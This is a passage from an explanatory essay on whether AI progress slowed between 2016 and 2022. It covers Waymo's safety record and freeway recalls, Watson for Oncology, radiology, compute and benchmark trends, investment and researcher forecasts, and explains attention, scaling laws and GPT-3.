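Those miles don't complete the test. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not to blame, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault. With that death included, the fleet needs at least 435 million miles. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also told Sataua that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system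 that is no longer on the road.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had roughly three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. The company adjusted the human figures for the districts where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The human average still includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't represent a careful driver.

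The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body financed by insurers, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes for Waymo's cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Nobody can say whether other companies' cars do as well because, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that publishes how far its cars drive without a driver.

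Waymo's comparisons all leave out freeways, where its cars had safety problems in 2026. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It suspended them everywhere in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and began bringing them back in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

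Waymo also filed two recalls, each seemingly covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks, none causing a collision or injury, and reports that one of the recalls still had no fix on 30 November. Waymo had tried to fix the closed-lane problem with new software on 6 November. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

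Seltz-Axmacher's rare situations are therefore still a problem, even though the cars are more capable. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week constantly meets police officers directing traffic, which a single driver seldom does. Unlike in 2020, these situations now restrict where a working service may operate.

### Watson and cancer

IBM's Watson became famous in February 2011, when it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large collection of text for possible answers and ranked them by how well the evidence supported each one. IBM then turned to medicine. No doctor can read everything that researchers publish, and IBM hoped Watson would use the medical literature and patients' records to recommend treatments.

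IBM Watson's first large cancer project, with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, began in 2012. The hospital let the contract run out in 2016 without using the system to treat patients outside a pilot. University auditors found that the hospital had spent more than $62 million on the project. One obstacle was that the Watson tool did not work with the hospital's new patient records system.

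A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it largely on invented patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. In one test case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

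How often Watson's advice matched that of local doctors varied widely. Eliza Strickland's *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019) cites a study in India in which it did so for 93% of breast cancer patients, and one in South Korea in which it did so for only 49% of colon cancer patients. Even high agreement was not much of a selling point, since doctors gain little from software that recommends what they would have done anyway.

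Strickland also describes a weakness in Watson that resembles the problem of rare situations. American regulators had approved a cancer drug after dramatic results in just 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists understood why the drug worked, so they immediately began testing all their lung cancer patients for the gene it targets. Watson looked for statistical patterns, and four cases were too few to change its advice.

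In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of Watson Health to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. The companies did not publish a price, but press reports put it at a little over $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build the business.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans, a task that looks ideal for neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural network training, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that the networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

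Hospitals did not follow this advice. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, as Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and employers had trouble filling vacancies. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

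He has a case on image analysis. In a Swedish trial, about 106,000 women had their breast cancer scans read either by two radiologists, the usual practice in Europe, or with the support of AI. The software scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Women in the AI group were also 12% less likely to receive a cancer diagnosis between two screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading with AI.

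The trial showed that software can save a lot of labour on one task, but not that it could work alone, because it compared radiologists with software to radiologists without it. Mousa gives several reasons why this saving has not reduced employment. Programs that do well on a benchmark often do worse on scans from a hospital whose patients and machines differ from those in the training data. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis without a doctor. Radiologists in one study spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest on colleagues, patients and procedures. Faster reading can also increase the demand for scans.

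### Slow technology or slow adoption?

Economists had an explanation for such delays before most of them became obvious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2017) asked why output per hour of work in the United States had grown by only 1.3% a year since 2005, less than half the rate of the previous decade, even though AI was making impressive progress. They considered whether the hopes for AI were false, the statistics missed the gains, or a few companies were capturing them. They preferred the explanation that a technology with many uses takes decades to raise productivity, because companies first have to invent new products, train people and reorganise work around it.

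Electricity is their best example. About half of American factories still had none in 1919, some thirty years after suitable power systems became available. Many early adopters had simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Such investment can even lower measured productivity at first. The economists noted that companies had put about $80 billion into driverless cars between 2014 and 2017 while selling almost no rides. They estimated that this alone could have reduced measured productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year.

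The theory is hard to refute because one can describe almost any failed product as a success that needs more time. To distinguish slow adoption from a technical plateau, we need to know when the technology became good enough. If it passed a demanding test years before people used it widely, adoption was the bottleneck.

Mammography fits this pattern. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, in the middle of the supposed slowdown, with software that already worked. Researchers could not publish the full results until 2026 because they had to wait to see which women developed cancer between screenings. Other reasons for the delay, such as regulation and radiologists' other duties, are also the kind the economists had in mind.

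Driverless cars were delayed mainly by slow technical progress towards an extremely high standard of reliability, more than by slow adoption. In 2019 GM's engineers postponed the launch because the car was not good enough, so GM had no finished car waiting for permission or customers. The technology was still improving rather than stuck on a plateau, as safety drivers had to intervene less often every year and Waymo's cars eventually worked. Adoption became a larger part of the story after 2020, as Waymo mapped cities, built up its fleet and negotiated with regulators. Even then, the freeway restrictions of 2026 came from mistakes the cars had made.

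Watson for Oncology is the worst fit for the economists' theory. IBM already had much of what a new technology normally lacks at first: contracts with famous hospitals, a worldwide sales force and billions of dollars for acquisitions. But it lacked software whose advice was both reliable and new to the doctors who paid for it.

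## What the numbers for 2016 to 2022 show

Compute, test scores, investment and researchers' forecasts are better evidence about AI as a whole than late self-driving cars and a failed cancer adviser, which reflect what a few companies chose to promise. Only some of these measures show a slowdown. The compute used in the largest training runs hardly grew for about three years, and investment rose slowly in 2019 and 2020. But over the same years, programs passed human scores on language tests almost as fast as researchers could write new tests.

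### The compute trend that OpenAI found

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 blog post, is the best-known measurement of the period. It estimated the compute used in well-known training runs since AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012. By late 2017 the largest run had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, so compute had doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI noted that doubling every two years, roughly the traditional pace of computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

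Few papers stated their compute, so OpenAI estimated it. During training, AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and classifying one image takes about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions. Learning from an image takes about three times as much calculation as classifying it, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. Multiplying these numbers gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI checked this using the speed of the two graphics cards AlexNet trained on and its training time of five to six days, and got nearly the same answer.

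Most of the growth came from spending more money to run more chips at once. The chips for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, so companies could afford to spend much more. OpenAI thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

The cost of the largest experiments could not keep growing at that rate for long. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and found that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, the largest run of May 2020 would have cost between $700 million and $2.3 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that month, cost about $4.6 million to train, according to an estimate cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

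### Two estimates for AlphaGo Zero

In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. By Lyzhov's count, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a program almost three years older. To stay on OpenAI's trend, a model would have needed about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $200 million or more.

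The best-known database of AI models, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, now contradicts the figure of 1.5. It lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23, almost 500 times as much. An earlier Epoch AI overview instead listed AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention the revision, but the details that DeepMind published are enough to reconstruct both estimates.

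AlphaGo Zero's network needs about 34 billion operations to evaluate one Go position. In its 40-day main run, the program played 29 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and the network trained on 6.3 billion positions from those games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the compute divides as follows:

| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the network | 6.3 billion positions × 34 billion operations × 3 | 6.5 × 10^20 |
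| Playing the practice games | 29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 34 billion operations | 3.2 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero matches the compute used to adjust the network alone, while older estimates also included the games it played against itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* allowed contributors to estimate compute from either the time that chips were running or the number of parameter updates. The two methods give the same result for AlexNet but differ by a factor of about 500 for AlphaGo Zero, because nearly all of its chips were used to play Go. Similarly, only 64 of the 5,064 chips that Epoch AI lists for AlphaZero were used to train the network.

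Both estimates are sound, but they measure different things. The larger number is the right one for the size of the project, because DeepMind had to generate the practice games and the network could not have learned without them. The smaller number is a fairer match for GPT-3, which learned from text that people had already written. Lyzhov's 1.5 is therefore a reasonable comparison of the computation used in two projects, but a poor guide to the trend, because it starts from a program that needed an enormous amount of computation to produce its own training data.

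The slowdown that Lyzhov described disappears if we exclude the practice games. The last column of this table compares the largest run in Epoch AI's current list in May 2015, May 2018 and May 2021.

| Period | Doublings, by Lyzhov's count | Doublings, by Epoch AI's present figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | about 10 | 4.9 |
| 2018 to 2021 | less than 1 | 5.2 |

The numbers instead show a slowdown in the growth of training compute from 2016 to 2019. Google's translation system of September 2016 took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and three years later the record was only a third higher. It then rose 36-fold in the eight months to GPT-3. The estimate for the translation system is rough, because OpenAI's version of it includes a guessed factor of about 32 for the extra data in the commercial product. But even without that system, the record rose only fourfold between November 2016 and September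 2019.

If the practice games are included, the plateau comes later, lasting from October 2017 to the autumn of 2021. With or without them, the compute of the largest single run hardly grew for three to four years in the middle of the period. This is the best numerical evidence for a slowdown, although the size of the largest run depends on what one or two laboratories decide to do.

### Slower growth at the top, faster growth in language

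In 2024 Epoch AI used a steadier measure, counting every model that was among the ten largest when it came out. Their compute grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and mid-2020, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold a year. The change could have come at any time between late 2016 and the summer of 2019. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling amounts to more than elevenfold growth a year, so the slowdown was considerable, but at 4.2-fold a year compute still doubled about every six months.

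Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been using far less compute than was available. They could scale up quickly for some years by filling existing clusters of graphics chips, but training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed better hardware and purpose-built clusters. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which Sevilla and colleagues mention, came too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018. During the shortage, graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price.

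Sevilla and colleagues also question whether there was a single trend to slow down. In their data, the compute used to train ordinary models doubled every five to six months both before and after 2016. From late 2015, a few big companies also trained far larger models, starting with AlphaGo, and the compute of this group doubled only about every ten months. The researchers initially sorted the models into the two groups by eye, but the division still helps to explain why the compute of the largest runs grew only about 1,400-fold between the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, which was already far above the typical model of its day, and the model behind ChatGPT. Doubling every six months would have given roughly 10,000-fold growth.

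The compute used to train language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, according to Epoch AI, much faster than for the largest models overall. It could grow this fast because it started so low. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 2018, less than a three-hundredth of what Google had used for its translation system two years before. GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. By mid-2020 language models had caught up with the largest models of any kind, and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year. So while the record for training compute barely rose, companies were shifting their compute towards language, where it turned out to be especially useful.

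ChatGPT continued an existing trend in training compute, which had been growing steadily for more than two years before the public noticed a sudden jump in late 2022. Someone who started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and assumed fourfold growth a year would have predicted that the largest model in March 2023 would use about 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 came out that month and used about twice as much, which is a small error for such a forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth for the leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year.

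Training compute is a poor measure of new ideas. The paper that introduced the Transformer used only about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, so a list of record training runs would leave out the most influential design of the period. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to scale, leaving about a third for better methods. Compute is also a poor way to detect AI winters. When OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little sign of the field's booms and slumps.

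### Test scores

Image recognition improved fastest before AlphaGo's match. In the yearly competition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. The winner's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015. A careful human volunteer had an error rate of about 5.1%, which a Microsoft network slightly beat in February 2015.

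The competition ended in 2017, but researchers kept using the test with a stricter rule of one guess per photograph.

| End of year | Best accuracy on ImageNet, one guess |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 81% |
| 2017 | about 83% |
| 2018 | about 85% |
| 2019 | about 87% |
| 2020 | about 89% |
| 2021 | about 91% |
| 2022 | about 91% |

The error rate fell by about half in six years, after falling by a factor of seven in four years. The scoring rules for the two periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who followed AI through image recognition had reason to think the large improvements were over. Some of the remaining errors came from the test itself, because many photographs show several objects but have only one official label.

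Another problem was that researchers had been tuning their networks to the same test pictures for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure, and existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. But networks that had done better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, so the progress was real even though the scores were too high.

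Language tests had a very different history. In SQuAD, a program reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers questions about it. GLUE combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its designers released a harder set of tasks, SuperGLUE, when programs were about to outperform people on GLUE.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Human score | First program above the human score |
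|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact answers) | June 2016 | 40 | 82.3 | January 2018 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 89.8 | January 2021 |

None of the three benchmarks lasted two years. The fastest gains came after October 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that other researchers could adapt to each task with a little extra training. Few people outside the field had reason to follow this, since a point on GLUE is hard to picture and even the best systems on the list could not hold a conversation.

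These human scores are a low bar because they came from paid online workers who had little time and sometimes disagreed about the right answer. A program could also score well without understanding much. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage, one that would not confuse a human reader, and the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%. In January 2018 the press reported that computers now read better than people, a claim that went far beyond what the test measured.

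Fixed tests also stop being informative once programs score near the maximum, so their results are hard to join into one long series. The research organisation METR avoided this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by timing how long skilled people needed for a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about nine seconds for GPT-3, and a little over half a minute for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT.

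Between 2019 and 2022 this length therefore doubled about every nine months, fairly close to METR's average of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The series shows no plateau before ChatGPT, but METR calculated it years afterwards and had only a handful of models from before 2022, all of them from OpenAI. Steady growth was easy to overlook because a model that could do nine-second tasks, though more than four times as capable as GPT-2 by this measure, was still of no use to most people.

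### Money and attention

Investors were more cautious than one would expect from the test scores. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, shows that investment in AI start-ups rose from $1.3 billion in 2010 to more than $40 billion in 2018, after which growth nearly stopped.

| Year | Change in private investment in AI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | +5.7% |
| 2020 | +9.3% |
| 2021 | more than doubled |
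| 2022 | −26.7% |

The number of newly funded companies fell every year from 2018 to 2020, so the money was going to fewer start-ups. This fits Seltz-Axmacher's failure to raise money for Starsky. But total investment was still about $40 billion a year and grew slowly for two years, which is far from an AI winter.

Yearly figures for AI investment reflect financial markets as much as AI itself. Investment boomed in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and venture capitalists were putting large sums into technology companies of every kind, so the boom does not show that investors foresaw ChatGPT. When rates rose in 2022, AI investment fell for the first time in a decade, even though Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT were released that year.

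The dollar amounts are also subject to large revisions. The 2022 edition of the AI Index put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion. The 2023 edition reported $91.9 billion for 2022, a fall of 26.7%, which implies a revised 2021 figure of about $125 billion, a third higher than the original.

Attention to AI rose after products were released instead. According to the AI Index, companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, mentioned AI in 266 of their quarterly calls with investors in 2022 and in 394 a year later. The number nearly doubled from 2018 to 2023, so most of that increase came in the year after ChatGPT. Executives talk about what they think investors want to hear, so these counts reflect how fashionable AI was more than how much companies used it.

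Public opinion moved at the same time. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2021, 37% of Americans said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by August 2023. It had barely changed between the first two surveys, although the first popular image generators came out in that period.

### What researchers expected

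AI researchers did not move their forecasts later between 2016 and 2022, which suggests that they did not find progress disappointing. In 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's match, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer of 352 researchers was a 50% chance by 2061. When Grace's group repeated the question in the summer of 2022, the combined answer of 738 researchers put the date at about 2060.

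Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast moved by about one year. Researchers as a group had apparently seen roughly as much progress as they expected. They gave their 2022 answers after GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 but before ChatGPT. When Grace's group put the question to 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Researchers had been able to read the papers all along, but they changed their minds at about the same time as the public.

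The exact years are not very reliable, because most of the researchers who received the surveys did not reply and small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2116. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than any single date because the wording stayed the same.

Researchers misjudged how soon AI would be able to do some tasks. In 2016 they expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays in 2022. Driving a truck turned out to be much harder, even though Starsky had put one on a public highway without a driver in 2019.

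## Language models from the Transformer to GPT-3

ChatGPT's ability to write essays in 2022 came from research that had progressed from a translation program in June 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020. During that time, researchers at Google and OpenAI found a network design that could use many chips efficiently at once, trained it on unlabelled text, and measured how fast it improved with size. Newspapers covered this work widely only once before GPT-3, in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to publish a text generator. The rest appeared as scores on research benchmarks or as small improvements to services people already used.

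### Attention

Before 2017, most language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Computing the summary after the tenth word requires the summary after the ninth, so the computer can't work on both at once. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of operations simultaneously, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle. The summary also has to retain information from the start of a long text through hundreds of updates.

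Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. In their design, the Transformer, every word can draw information directly from other words through a calculation called **attention**. Take the sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it broke". To predict "broke", a network has to connect "it" with "glass", which it can do in four steps:

1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and computes three further lists from it: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the word has to offer, and the value is that information.
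2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of each word so far, including "it" itself, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This gives each word a score. Suppose "glass" scores 3, "Anna" scores 1 and the other four words score 0.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. "Glass" gets 75%, "Anna" 10% and each of the others a little under 4%.
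4. It adds up the values of all the words in these proportions. The new representation of "it" now consists mostly of information about the glass, which makes "broke" a likely next word.

In the paper's notation, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, softmax is the operation in step 3, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that training stalls.

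The network repeats the calculation in several layers, and each layer of the standard version has eight separate sets of queries, keys and values. Training determines what each set picks out, without anyone specifying which words belong together. In one trained network, Vaswani and colleagues found several sets in the fifth layer that connected the verb "making" with the words "more difficult" much later in the sentence.

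Within a layer, the calculation for "it" doesn't depend on the result for "and", so the computer can process all the words at once. A Transformer takes no more consecutive steps for a text of 1,000 words than for a text of ten, whereas a recurrent network takes a hundred times as many. This works in training because the whole text is already available, and the program hides the later words from each position so that the network can't copy the answer. A Transformer still has to generate new text one word at a time. Attention also requires much more computation for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

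The researchers tested the Transformer on translation. After 3.5 days of training on one machine with eight graphics chips, it scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test that measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems. Training the French version took less than a quarter of the computation used for the previous best single model. Specialists had reason to be impressed, but a two-point gain on a translation test was not newsworthy, and the paper did not mention chatbots. The researchers planned to try the design on images, audio and video next.

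### Text as its own answer key

Supervised learning had limited earlier networks to data that people could label. **Pretraining** on text doesn't require people to label anything, because the right answer is the next word in the text. "Anna dropped the glass and it broke" provides six training examples, from predicting "dropped" after "Anna" to predicting "broke" at the end, and a Transformer can process all six at once.

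For each exercise, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its error, called the **loss**, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word. If the actual word is "broke", the loss is 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.7 at 50%. Training reduces the average loss. In practice, models predict **tokens**, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's data has about 1.4 tokens per English word.

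Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict words. Grammar helps almost everywhere, geography helps after "The capital of Peru is", and recognizing whether a reviewer liked a film helps with the last line of the review. A model learns such knowledge only as far as it improves prediction, but the internet contains so much text that even fairly rare knowledge comes up many times.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Main result |
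|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 0.1 billion | About 7,000 unpublished books | Best scores on 9 of 12 language tasks, after extra training on each |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 0.3 billion | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | Best scores on 11 tasks, after extra training on each |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages | Coherent text over several paragraphs |
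| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages | New tasks from a few examples, without extra training |

GPT-1 and BERT still needed some labelled data. Developers first pretrained the model and then **fine-tuned** it, meaning they continued training it on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a review is positive. Unlike with GPT-1, Google pretrained BERT by hiding about 15% of the words in a text and having it fill them in using the words on both sides. This made BERT good at analysing text but badly suited to writing it.

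According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" in language research. In October 2019 Google began using BERT in its search engine, and expected it to improve about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT was probably the most widely used language model of the period, but people who searched saw the same page as before with somewhat better results, and could not tell that a new kind of AI was involved.

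### The release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and was trained on web pages linked from Reddit with at least three upvotes, which OpenAI took as a rough sign that someone had found the page worthwhile. The model could continue a given opening for several paragraphs. In its best-known sample, it wrote a news report about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

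OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and Wired ran a similar one. Many researchers were annoyed, some because they suspected a publicity stunt and others because they couldn't check results from a model they didn't have. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called his blog post on the affair *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

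The press had covered GPT-2's possible danger and OpenAI's secrecy, but few articles explained that the improvement had come mainly from making an existing model larger and training it on more text. Readers therefore had little reason to expect a much better model a year later. By the time people could try the full GPT-2, it was no longer news, and whatever it wrote soon lost coherence. It was also useless for answering questions, getting 4% right on a set of real questions that people had typed into Google.

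### The scaling law

In January 2020 OpenAI put numbers on the benefits of size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L fell along a simple curve as the training compute C increased:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens. The formula assumes that the model is the best size for its compute and has enough text to train on. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

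If the loss starts at 3.0, a tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 2.67, raising the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to about 7%. That is a small gain for so much compute, but the curve was reliable over a huge range, and a small average gain can include large gains on particular skills. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

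The details of the design mattered surprisingly little. With the same number of parameters, a network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice between a Transformer and a recurrent network did matter, because the recurrent networks in the study predicted the first words of a passage as well as Transformers but fell behind later in the passage, where there was more earlier text to use.

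For a laboratory, the value of the formula was that cheap experiments could predict the result of an expensive one. The cost of an experiment is easy to work out too. For each token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much calculation as running the model, as it did for AlexNet, which makes six operations per parameter and token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

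6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

This agrees with the figure in Epoch AI's database. It is also about a hundred times more compute than the curve had covered, so GPT-3 tested whether the curve held beyond that range. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the loss deviated only slightly, if at all, from the predicted line. The two papers share several authors, including Kaplan, but a wrong prediction would have been expensive and embarrassing for OpenAI.

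### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

Beyond a lower loss, OpenAI wanted to know whether a large enough model could perform tasks without fine-tuning, because having to collect thousands of labelled examples for each task limits a language model's usefulness. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by putting a handful of solved examples in its input, followed by an unsolved one for it to complete. For French translation, the input might contain a few English words with their French equivalents, then another English word. In this method, called **few-shot learning**, the model's parameters don't change, so it has to pick up the task from the input. The input could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

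| Test | GPT-3 with a few examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% for the best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% for the best earlier model |
| SuperGLUE | 71.8 | 69.0 for fine-tuned BERT, 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 50% for guessing |
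| Word analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance test | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |

GPT-3's SuperGLUE result is less impressive than its trivia score but more important. The model was given 32 examples of each task, while BERT had trained on 125,000 in total. GPT-3 scored far below the best specialised models, so anyone who followed only record scores could have overlooked it. Its advantage was that one model could attempt all of these tasks, and others that nobody had prepared it for.

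The ability to do arithmetic appeared abruptly as the models grew. GPT-3 solved all 2,000 two-digit additions in a test and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of those with four digits and a tenth of those with five. The next smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of anything harder. GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in its training text, and its mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1.

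Other scores deserve more caution. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a programming error left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers estimated that the leftover questions made little difference on most tests, and they marked or left out the results they suspected.

An experiment also tested the fears about fake news. About 80 Americans per model read news articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time about GPT-3's, which is hardly better than chance. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3 could sustain a longer text.

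GPT-3 attracted more attention than the earlier models, mostly from programmers. OpenAI gave access to developers from a waiting list, and their demonstrations spread on social media in the summer of 2020. In September the Guardian published an opinion piece that its editors had assembled from GPT-3's output. But GPT-3 was difficult to use because it continued a text instead of following a request. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. To get an article, they had to include three complete articles in the prompt. OpenAI later solved much of this problem with instruction tuning, which let people use the model's abilities without knowing such tricks.

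### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues had also recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Their own measurements seem to contradict this, since increasing the text tenfold reduced the loss more than increasing the parameters tenfold did. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model reaches a lower loss from the same amount of text, so it needs less text to reach a given loss.

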